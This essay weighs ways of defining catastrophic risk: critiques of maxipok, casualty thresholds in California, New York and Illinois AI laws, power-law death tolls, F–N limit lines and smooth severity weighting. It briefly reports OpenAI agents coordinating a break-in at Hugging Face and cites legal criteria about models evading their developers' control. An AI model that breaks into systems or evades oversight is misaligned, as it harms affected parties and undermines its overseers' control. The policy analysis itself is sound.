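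MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and ten neutral years otherwise. The gamble would be better if the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as the best you have had. Intuitively it isn't clearly better, though this may only reflect a lack of imagination. Evolution could have limited human joy because a person can die within minutes but can't gain anything as important to their genes that quickly. Other kinds of minds might be capable of much more joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about how good the best possible experience could be.

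### Divided resources and divided opinions

Two of their objections apply whichever defense of Dichotomy one prefers. The first is that different groups may control different parts of the future. Star systems may be easy to defend because they are so far apart, so an early division of space could last indefinitely. If groups that produce valorium hold 30 percent of the resources, the future is about 30 percent as valuable as the best possible future, and their share could be any other size. Slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values would improve the future without preventing an existential catastrophe.

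Division could also make surviving futures more alike. If 10,000 groups each had an independent 10 percent chance of producing valorium, the share that succeeded would almost always be between 9 and 11 percent. Nearly all surviving futures would then be about equally good, and the main task would be to survive until the division. But the groups probably wouldn't be independent, since they would inherit values and institutions from the same few founders. Even if they were, raising each group's chance from 10 to 11 percent would make the whole future about a tenth better.

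MacAskill and Assadi's other objection is that nobody should be confident about convergence, ceilings or valorium. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views. On one, the future is equally likely to be worthless or the best possible. On the other, every value in between is equally likely. That person should assign a 40 percent chance to the future being worth between 10 and 90 percent of the best possible one.

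This averaging could fail if the stakes were much higher on the view that supports Dichotomy, because that view would then dominate the expected value even if it were unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi object that this reasoning leads to ever more extreme views, with expected value growing without limit. Someone who gives extra weight to the view that the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest should give even more to the view that they are a hundred thousand times better, unless it is at least a hundred times less credible. This is a good reason to distrust the reasoning, but it doesn't show how much weight Dichotomy deserves.

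Maxipok might still be right if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that values, institutions or the distribution of power could become permanent this century, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking its goals against stored backups. A dictator who held power for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive during those twenty years.

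They propose that people who care about the long term should work on any event if decisions made around it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is as conventional as one at 0.2 percent, but it doesn't treat everything on one side as equally bad, and nobody has to decide what "drastic" means. *Against Maxipok*, a summary published by their research group, Forethought, adds that none of this makes reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms.

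### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Defenders of maxipok answer that MacAskill and Assadi are attacking something stronger than the rule of thumb Bostrom proposed. A single failure doesn't refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it leads people to good choices compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi test a more exact claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at preventing existential catastrophe. The world government example refutes that claim more easily than it refutes a rough guide.

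Maxipok needs only a weaker version of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the changes that could permanently move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. Each of these would be an existential catastrophe, so maxipok would cover most of what matters and miss a few cases in between. Nobody has shown this, but it is easier to believe than a claim about nearly all likely futures.

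Maxipok also has a practical advantage. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on which values should shape the future. People who try to improve the future directly could lock in their own mistakes. MacAskill and Assadi make a good case that better options than maxipok exist, but they don't show that people who went looking for them would do better on average.

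Their formula suggests that maxipok is a safe rule of thumb when an action changes the chance of extinction but hardly affects how good a surviving future would be. For a better vaccine, for example, maxipok and the full calculation agree. A world government, or a decision about who controls AGI, can change both, so it is worth estimating the trajectory impact, even roughly.

### Whose picture of a good future?

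Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the boundary of existential catastrophe depends on a contested idea of what the future should be. They trace Bostrom's definition to total utilitarianism, strong concern for the far future, and transhumanism, which values moving beyond the limits of human biology. The definition includes futures in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest feasible control over nature. It therefore puts a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would group them together.

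Cremer and Kemp argue that more neutral wording doesn't solve the problem. Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and leaves it to a later "Long Reflection" to decide what that potential is. But he wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level before it starts reflecting, and it can't identify the threats to its potential without some idea of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp would rather study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. They concede that nearly everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as a nuclear winter, and that extinction is probably among them. Their objection therefore applies mainly to the wider category of existential catastrophe and does little to undermine the extinction line.

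Cremer and Kemp also call the line between existential and merely global catastrophes "hazy and arbitrary", because nobody knows enough about how societies work to say which disasters would change humanity's long-term course. In 2002, Bostrom described even the worst past catastrophes as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy* responds that a threshold that excludes them is too high to be useful. Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom can't know these catastrophes had so little long-term effect.

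Bostrom agrees that the concept is partly evaluative, but his answer doesn't require a detailed picture of a good future. We may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so we should preserve our ability to learn what is good and change course. On this approach, a permanent dictatorship is bad because its subjects can never correct its mistakes, and people with very different values can recognize that problem. The billion-year society would be a catastrophe only if its members could no longer choose another path.

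Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody wants to keep every option open, since some options are dystopias, and we need values to say which. That is true, but rejecting a few terrible futures takes far less agreement than describing the best one. The ability to change course also comes in degrees, since people can change course more easily under a regime that tolerates some dissent than under one that tolerates none. Bostrom's answer therefore makes the boundary easier to accept but no more precise.

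## Are casualty thresholds any less arbitrary than extinction?

A casualty threshold avoids disputes about humanity's potential, because people who disagree about the best future can still agree on how many people have died. Three U.S. states now use one to define catastrophic risk from AI, and all three set it at 50.

California was the first, with SB 53, a law it enacted in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text archived by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. In the incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological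 or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. An incident in which a faulty diagnostic program killed 51 hospital patients would probably not qualify, because the program would have done none of these things.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) repeats this definition almost word for word. So does the text of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), from before the governor signed it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine confirms in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the enacted definition is "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

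OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety policy, sets its threshold for severe harm higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set a higher threshold still in the introduction to their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They counted a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a global catastrophe, considered one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses too small, and deliberately left the range in between vague.

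| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
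| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Around $100 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million killed | $10 trillion in economic losses | $1 million |

The last column divides each monetary threshold by the number of people. The results differ by a factor of about 100, partly because the definitions count different harms. The state laws leave out economic damage other than property damage, and Bostrom and Ćirković leave out injuries. The five definitions therefore don't share a single scale of severity.

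### Where the numbers came from

Legislators halved the casualty threshold in SB 53 while the bill was before them. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and the committee's September analysis gives it as more than 50. The September analysis lists the main changes since the earlier version, which narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. For example, legislators dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list omits the lower casualty threshold, which made the bill broader. Because the $1 billion figure stayed the same, the implied dollar value per person doubled from $10 million to $20 million.

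The July version counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law counts only harm from a single incident, and this change may matter more than the number. Suppose a hacker uses an AI system to attack 20 hospitals over a month, and six patients die in each. The July version would have counted 120 deaths from one course of conduct, above its line of 100. Under the final law, a court might see 20 incidents with six deaths each, all far below the lower line of 50.

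New York took its casualty threshold from California. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, aiming it at events that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it. She and the bill's sponsor agreed on a version that took much of its wording from California. She signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

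Illinois legislators also had two bills with higher thresholds before them. HB 3506 drew the line at more than 100 people, and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* drew it at 100 or more, so an event with exactly 100 victims would have met only the second threshold. Three states now use 50, but that is weak evidence that 50 is the right number, since at least one of them copied it from another.

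The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals" without giving a number. The current version specifies "thousands" but keeps the old figure of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That is a reason for a high number, but not for choosing thousands over hundreds or tens of thousands. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document, so the number may change again.

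### Why a power law offers no place for a line

If death tolls follow a power law, we can't use past disasters to find a less arbitrary casualty threshold, because the curve has no step at 50 deaths, at 500 or anywhere between them. With a tail exponent of α = 0.67, raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 500 divides the number of qualifying events by about 4.7, and so does raising it from 500 to 5,000.

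The table starts with 10,000 events that each kill at least 50 people and shows how many would remain above higher thresholds. The last column gives the share of those events that kill at least ten times the threshold number.

| Threshold (deaths) | Events at or above it | Share at least ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 100 | 6,285 | 21% |
| 500 | 2,138 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 845 | 21% |
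| 10 million | 3 | 21% |

The last column is the same in every row, so an official who knew only these proportions could not work out where the threshold was. The official could do so if death tolls followed an exponential distribution. If tolls averaged 100 deaths, for example, an event that had reached 50 would have about a 1 percent chance of reaching 500, but one that had reached 500 would have practically no chance of reaching 5,000. A threshold could then go at the size beyond which events were too rare to plan for.

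The exponent of 0.67 comes from wars with more than 25,000 deaths, and nobody knows whether AI disasters follow it, so the numbers in the table are illustrative. With Richardson's steeper slope for small quarrels, the number of events would fall by a factor of about 25 for each tenfold increase in deaths, instead of 4.7. If AI disasters followed a log-normal distribution, as epidemics may, they would have a typical size, but officials would still have to choose how far above it to draw the line. A different exponent or distribution would change how many events exceed a threshold, but it wouldn't create a step in the distribution at which to set one.

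A natural break could still come from something other than the frequency of events, such as hospital capacity. If a region's hospitals can treat 50 badly injured people at once, the 51st may die for lack of a bed. But a small town would reach that point with far fewer injuries than a large city, and an attack spread over several cities might never reach it. A legal threshold based on hospital capacity would therefore have to vary from place to place.

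Scale invariance also doesn't make all thresholds equally good. An agency that investigates every event above 50 deaths would have 4.7 times as many cases as one that starts at 500. The first agency would learn more and spend more, and it might have too few staff to investigate the largest events properly. These are sensible reasons to choose one threshold over another, but they depend on the agency's budget and purpose.

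### What a threshold discards

Suppose an agency scores safety measures by how many events they keep from crossing a threshold of 50 deaths. A measure that cuts an event's deaths from 10,000 to 100 saves 9,900 lives but scores zero, because the event is still above the threshold. A measure that cuts deaths from 60 to 40 saves 20 lives and scores one.

An agency that only counts events above a casualty threshold could miss almost all the benefit of a good safety measure. Suppose the death tolls of events that kill at least 50 people follow a power law with α = 0.67, capped at the world population, so that the average toll is about 77,000. If a reliable way of shutting AI systems down stopped every event at 1,000 deaths, the average would fall to about 306. Expected deaths would fall by 99.6 percent, but the number of events that kill at least 50 people would stay the same.

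Counting events also misstates the benefit of measures that reduce every toll by the same proportion. Halving all tolls halves the number of deaths, but it reduces the number of events above the line by only 37 percent at α = 0.67, which understates the benefit, and by 62 percent at α = 1.4, which overstates it.

A casualty threshold leaves out events just below it. SB 53 partly avoids this by setting lower thresholds for reporting. A developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model, or the theft of its internal parameters, if either causes any death or bodily injury. These reports can help an agency learn from small failures, which matters if the largest disasters are too rare to learn from.

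### Why have a line at all?

A company needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a legal duty applies to it. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours.

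Even when a threshold determines whether a company has a duty, the care it must take and the penalty for violating that duty can vary continuously. New York's penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. SB 53 declares that developers should take care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks.

SB 53 also includes useful criteria for judging whether a threshold is practical. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. It must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check it. The training threshold of 10²⁶ calculations meets these criteria well, but the casualty threshold doesn't, because nobody can predict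 whether a model would contribute to 49 casualties or 51. In practice, companies will have to read it as "dozens of people". The required review doesn't include the casualty number, so that number may stay at 50 by default.

Legislators can also agree on a number more easily than on a curve of severity. If they set a threshold at 50, they don't have to decide how much worse a million deaths are than a thousand, or whether extinction is worse than both for reasons beyond the death toll. One legislator may choose 50 because terrorist attacks of that size frighten the public, and another because California chose it. Once several states use the same definition, a company can assess its risks once for all of them, which would be just as useful if they had all chosen 100.

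The difference between a catastrophe and a lesser harm can be real even if nobody can say why 50 deaths are catastrophic and 49 aren't. Critics can object that the category then means nothing, but this resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that no pile of sand is a heap. The same reasoning would show that eight billion deaths aren't a catastrophe, which is absurd. Under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition, 10,000 deaths are clearly not a global catastrophe and 10 million clearly are, with an unclear range between them.

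The paradox is a reason to keep the category of catastrophe, but not to draw a line at any particular number within it. Someone who thinks each death makes an outcome worse by the same amount can explain the paradox without any line, because a million tiny steps add up to a large difference.

The age of majority is a convention, like a speed limit. People mature gradually, but most U.S. states set the age at 18, Alabama at 19 and Mississippi at 21. Courts could assess each teenager's maturity instead, but that would be slow, expensive and open to prejudice. A fixed age treats some mature 17-year-olds unfairly, but it is predictable and leaves officials little room to favor anyone.

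AI casualty thresholds differ from speed limits and age limits in two ways. Speed and age limits apply to millions of people every year, so governments can see what happens when they change them. Casualty thresholds are new, and governments have almost no such experience with them. Drivers and teenagers also can't easily change their measured speed or age, whereas AI developers do much of their own risk assessment. A company that wants to avoid a duty therefore has a reason to estimate that the harm its model could cause falls below the threshold. Outside audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, protect against this better than a more carefully chosen number would.

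### Triggers and measures

The arbitrariness objection is strongest against thresholds used to measure how bad events are. If a threshold of 50 casualties is meant to mark a real change in badness, its defenders have to say what changes with the 51st victim, and nothing does. The examples of discarded information all come from using thresholds this way.

If the casualty threshold only triggers a duty, the lack of a natural break at 50 is not an objection to it. A critic has to show that another number would work better, for instance because the current one produces too many reports to read or misses too many serious incidents.

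People can use the same threshold to define an event and to measure how bad it is. Grey and Segerie use their categories to help decide how to divide limited resources, so their threshold of about 10 percent of the world population is partly a measure of badness. They give the 1918 flu, with 50 to 100 million deaths, as an example of a catastrophe above it. Those deaths were only about 3 to 6 percent of the people then alive, so the flu qualifies only because they count everyone affected. The forecasting tournament set its threshold at 10 percent because forecasters need a precise event to predict, but anyone who reads it as the point where disasters start to matter is using it as a measure of badness.

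OpenAI's threshold also has both roles. It is a trigger because it determines which harms the framework mainly addresses, but OpenAI justifies it by the size of those harms. A single threshold can't match attention to the size of each risk, because it puts an event that kills 5,000 people in the same category as one that kills 5 billion. OpenAI does say that its other safety work covers many harms below the threshold.

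As a measure of severity, extinction is less arbitrary than any casualty number because humanity can't recover from it, though the chance of recovery may be lost somewhat before the last death. Extinction can't serve as a trigger for reports or investigations, because nobody would be left to carry them out, so a law meant to prevent it has to act on something that happens earlier.

Companies already use triggers based on a model's capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding required stronger safeguards during development and before release, regardless of how many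 casualties the company expected. The line between "Critical" and the level below it is also a convention, but testers can check which side a model is on before it harms anyone.

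## How would a smooth weighting of severity work?

An agency that only counts events above a casualty threshold treats 5,000 deaths and 5 billion alike. Under *smooth weighting*, each event's weight rises continuously with its death toll. The simplest method raises the toll to a power, giving an event that kills N people a weight of N^β. The *weighting exponent*, β, determines how quickly the weight grows with the toll.

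If an event's weight is its number of deaths raised to the power β, then at β = 1 every death counts equally, whether it happens alone or alongside a million others. At β = 2, an event with ten times as many deaths weighs 100 times as much, while at β = 0.5 it weighs only about three times as much.

To score a danger, an analyst multiplies the weight of each possible event by its probability and adds up the results for every size:

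total weight = Σ P(N = n) × n^β

A smooth weighting can score a risk by multiplying its probability by n^β, where n is the number of deaths. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and an engineered virus has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing a million. At β = 1, the plant scores 10 and the virus scores 1. At β = 1.5, the plant scores about 316 and the virus scores 1,000. The ranking reverses at β = 4/3, so people who agree on the probabilities and death tolls can still disagree about which risk is worse.

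### Which sizes dominate the total

Most dangers can produce events of many sizes. If their death tolls follow a power law with tail exponent α, and we weight each event by its death toll raised to the power β, we can divide the tolls into tenfold bands and compare them. Events in each band are 10^α times rarer than events in the band below, but each weighs 10^β times as much, so each band contributes 10^(β − α) times as much to the total as the one below.

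The same result follows from the density of the power law, which is αn₀^α × n^(−α−1), where n₀ is the smallest toll at which the law holds. Multiplying by n^β and integrating over the band from a deaths to 10a gives:

band total = αn₀^α × a^(β−α) × (10^(β−α) − 1)/(β − α)

Replacing a with 10a multiplies this integral by 10^(β−α). If β equals α, the integral is αn₀^α × ln 10 for every band.

The table shows each band's share of the total at β = 1, where the total is expected deaths. It leaves out tolls larger than a world population of eight billion.

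| Deaths | α = 0.67 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 8,000 | 0.6% | 14.3% | 68.4% |
| 8,000 to 80,000 | 1.2% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| 80,000 to 800,000 | 2.6% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| 800,000 to 8 million | 5.5% | 14.3% | 2.2% |
| 8 million to 80 million | 11.7% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| 80 million to 800 million | 25.0% | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| 800 million to 8 billion | 53.5% | 14.3% | 0.07% |

At α = 0.67, the top band contributes more than half the total, although only about 1 event in 13,000 falls in it. At α = 1, every band contributes equally. At α = 1.5, events with fewer than 80,000 deaths account for 90 percent of expected deaths, so an agency could nearly ignore the largest disasters. A higher β gives larger events more weight. At β = 2, large events dominate even when α is 1.5, because each band contributes about 3.2 times as much as the one below.

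Whenever β is at least as large as α, the total is infinite unless something limits the death toll. With a limit, the total is finite but depends heavily on how the curve ends, even though the weighting has no threshold. With Cirillo and Taleb's published parameters, the three ways of ending the war curve at the world population give average tolls of about 34 million, 30 million and 21 million deaths per large conflict. These averages are the β = 1 case, where the highest is 1.6 times the lowest. At β = 2, the ratio is 3.2.

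### Frequency–number curves

Engineers have compared accidents of different sizes for decades, usually with a *frequency–number curve*, or F–N curve. This exceedance curve plots the number of accidents per year that kill at least N people, with both axes on logarithmic scales, so a power law appears as a straight line with a slope of −α.

The idea goes back to F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. In 1967 he plotted the frequency of possible reactor accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine each would release, and drew a line that the accidents should stay below. Designers at the time sorted accidents into credible ones, which a reactor had to withstand, and incredible ones, which they could ignore, but Farmer thought there was no logical way to separate the two.

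Regulators later drew similar lines for deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that under such a criterion, the curve calculated for a system should in principle not rise above the limit line. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* describes such a line by its slope and the point where it crosses N = 1. At a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths is constant along the line, so a single type of accident has the same expected deaths wherever it falls on the line.

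In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a criterion that treats an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths (a slope of −1), the limit for accidents killing 1,000 or more is once in 100,000 years. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) reports a matching history, in which HSE set a limit of once in 10,000 years for accidents of that size in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter.

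The Dutch criterion for hazardous plants has a slope of −2 and starts at 10 deaths. The table compares the two lines.

| Deaths, at least | British line, slope −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 50 | once in 5,000 years | once in 2.5 million years |
| 100 | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 billion years |

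The 50 in the British criterion fixes the height of a sloping line, unlike the 50 in the American state laws on AI. Its limits for 49 and 51 deaths are therefore almost the same, at about once in 4,900 years and once in 5,100 years.

The slope of a limit line also implies a value of β. All tenfold bands contribute equally to the total when β equals α. For a system exactly on the British line, this happens at β = 1. On the Dutch line it happens at β = 2, which treats an accident with ten times the deaths as 100 times as bad.

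The two lines have slightly different legal roles, since Dutch officials now use theirs as a guide value, while the British line marks the top of a range. The safety consultancy Risktec describes three regions. Above the upper limit, only extraordinary circumstances can justify a risk. Below a much lower limit, the risk is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further reductions would be impracticable or cost grossly more than they are worth. An agency can therefore use a line and a sliding scale together.

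American dam regulators also use a slope of −1 for part of their guidelines because it keeps the expected loss of life per year constant, according to *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a LessWrong post. Regulators who agree on a slope can still disagree about how high to set the line. A survey cited by Anderson-Samways and colleagues found that the maximum tolerable frequency for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths ranged from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years in the Czech Republic. That millionfold difference between countries and industries is hard to explain except by convention.

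### Should one large accident count for more than many small ones?

A limit line steeper than −1, or a β above 1, expresses *scale aversion*, the view that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 in separate accidents. One reason for this view is that large accidents can destroy a whole community or overwhelm its hospitals. Another, mentioned by Anderson-Samways and colleagues, is that isolated deaths are often harder to prevent, while a catastrophe usually points to a serious safety failure.

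The main objection to scale aversion is that it leads to more deaths. Suppose an agency can afford either to prevent ten single deaths a year or to remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. Removing the accident risk saves one life a year on average. At β = 2, the accident scores 1,000 and the ten deaths score 10, so the agency would remove the accident risk and save nine fewer lives a year on average. Someone who thinks officials should save as many lives as they can will insist on β = 1. A defender of scale aversion has to explain what extra harm is done when many people die at once, and why preventing it is worth nine lives a year. Overwhelmed hospitals don't count as extra harm, because N already includes the people who die for lack of treatment.

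Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reviewed proposals to measure the social cost of an accident by the number of deaths, N, raised to a power, usually above 1. They concluded from several empirical studies that no function of deaths alone is good enough. One reason is that accidents are signals of future trouble. People may learn little about future risk from an accident that kills many in a familiar technology, while a small failure in a new technology can reveal that the whole design is unsafe.

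Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so N^β gives the break-in a weight of zero at every positive β. Yet the way the agents coordinated is a good reason to worry about later systems.

Smooth weighting can answer part of this objection. A signal is evidence about the future, so an analyst can leave the weight of the break-in at zero and raise the estimated probability of more serious events, which gives the danger a higher total. But this covers only what the accident reveals. Accidents also cause fear, lost trust and hasty new rules, none of which depends only on the number of dead. Expected deaths also leave out who bears a risk, who benefits from it and whether the people exposed to it agreed.

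### How limit lines lead to inconsistent decisions

Limit lines also have a problem that doesn't depend on their slope. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that these lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and inconsistent decisions. This is because an inspector who applies a line looks only at the point where a system's curve comes closest to it or exceeds it by most.

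If the British line is extended down to a single death, a system whose risk follows it exactly up to 1,000 deaths is just tolerable, and an inspector would accept it. That system kills about 0.075 people a year on average. A second system has only one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and is expected once in 9,000 years. That is slightly above the line, so the inspector must reject the second system, although it kills only about 0.011 people a year on average, about a seventh as many as the first.

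The line can also reverse a ranking for no good reason. Suppose a company is choosing between two designs for a plant. Design A could have an accident that kills 10 people once in 1,250 years, which is 80 percent of the limit for 10 deaths. Design B could have an accident that kills 100 people once in about 11,000 years, which is 90 percent of the limit for 100 deaths. Measured against the line, A looks safer. Now the company adds the same storage tank to both designs, and the tank could kill 10 people once in 2,000 years. Design A rises to 130 percent of the limit for 10 deaths and becomes intolerable. Design B stays at 90 percent of its limit, because the tank adds nothing to the frequency of accidents with 100 deaths. The tank is equally dangerous in both plants, yet adding it makes B look safer than A.

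Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing the expected *disutility*, or average harm, of accidents. The total weight is one measure of this. For any β, adding the tank raises both designs' totals by the same amount, so it can't change their order. An agency that still wants a limit can set one on the total.

### Risk thresholds for AI

AI developers rarely state how much risk they will accept in terms of severity and likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that safety-critical industries judge risks by multiplying the two, while frontier AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger safeguards. It describes these thresholds as poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal.

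xAI comes closer than most to a limit on harm. Its policy focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But it doesn't attach a probability to "non-trivial", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company a score of zero for expressing its tolerance as a product of severity and probability.

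*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers eventually express their tolerance as this product, which amounts to β = 1. One of its examples is a limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit does not specify the severity of the damage, which could range from a brief power cut to a national blackout.

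Anderson-Samways and colleagues propose a scheme closer to an F–N line. They compared industrial limits with the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which defined a catastrophe as 1,000 or more deaths. They tentatively suggest that ASL-4, the company's highest defined tier, should begin at a yearly probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion, and the tier below it at a probability 100 times lower. They suggest that the tolerated probability should fall tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, up to a million, which is a slope of −1.

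Under Anthropic's tentative threshold, a model would reach ASL-4 when AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths is already above 1 percent a year. On that estimate, the threshold would be at least 100 times higher than the most permissive industrial limit. Because the threshold is relative, it also moves with the background risk. If the risk without AI rose to 10 percent a year, the risk from AI could rise to 10 percent before a model reached the threshold.

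The proportional rule sets very low limits for the largest catastrophes. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, it is 1 in 10 million for a million deaths and 1 in 80 billion for eight billion. No test of an AI system could show that its risk was that low. The rule may still fairly describe the risk people would accept if they could measure it, but a developer can't use the rule to certify a model as safe.

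In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of AI danger and require developers to prove they stay below it. Their examples use the same limit, 1 in 100,000, for AI-enabled biological weapons, cyberattacks that threaten national security, and a loss of control that could lead to human extinction. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths (a slope of −1), it would be eight million times lower for killing everyone than for killing 1,000 people. Wasil and colleagues say their numbers are only illustrative, and a single category such as biological weapons can cover a wide range of death tolls.

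The harder problem is estimating the risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, agrees in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that limits on likelihood and harm are the most directly linked to effects on society. But it considers them difficult to apply for now because reliable estimates are hard to produce, whereas aviation regulators can draw on empirical data.

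Even where there are data, estimates vary. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* found that models of accident consequences differ so much that analysts may assign different levels of risk to the same plant. The Dutch responded by standardizing the method, because they considered comparable results more important than absolutely correct ones. Standardizing works better for ranking risks than for checking them against a fixed limit. If every estimate is ten times too high, a ranking by total weight stays the same, but a risk below the limit may appear to exceed it.

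### When the expected loss has no limit

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a standard risk assessment would appear to be infinite. Any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the assessment couldn't distinguish a 1 in 2 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in a trillion chance.

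The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion about climate change in 2009, which he called the *dismal theorem*. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in a future that might go very badly. An extra unit is worth more to someone who has less, and in his model its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose an extra unit becomes four times as valuable each time future consumption halves. If each halving is at most four times rarer than the one before, it adds at least as much to the expected value as the last one did, so the expected value is infinite.

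Weitzman argued that probabilities fall this slowly when people have to infer the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. The expected value of the extra unit is then infinite, and people should be willing to give up almost everything to secure it. The tenfold bands have the same structure, with the weight in place of the value of an extra unit. In both cases, the total has no limit if the probability doesn't fall fast enough to offset that growth.

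Other economists mostly accepted the mathematics but rejected the assumptions. William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is sufficiently heavy and the value of consumption rises without limit near zero. Robert Pindyck thought an unlimited value made little sense. If the value is capped, the expected value is finite even with a heavy tail, and depending on the cap, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. Weitzman had also considered a cap, related to the value people place on the survival of civilization, but found that the answer depended heavily on the level of the cap.

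Smooth weighting of deaths avoids the infinite total because no event can kill more than eight billion people. At β = 1, the expected toll of any single event is therefore at most eight billion. Adding 10¹⁶ future lives to the loss from extinction still gives a finite number. But the total still depends on the cap, because if extinction has a noticeable probability, adding more future lives raises the total.

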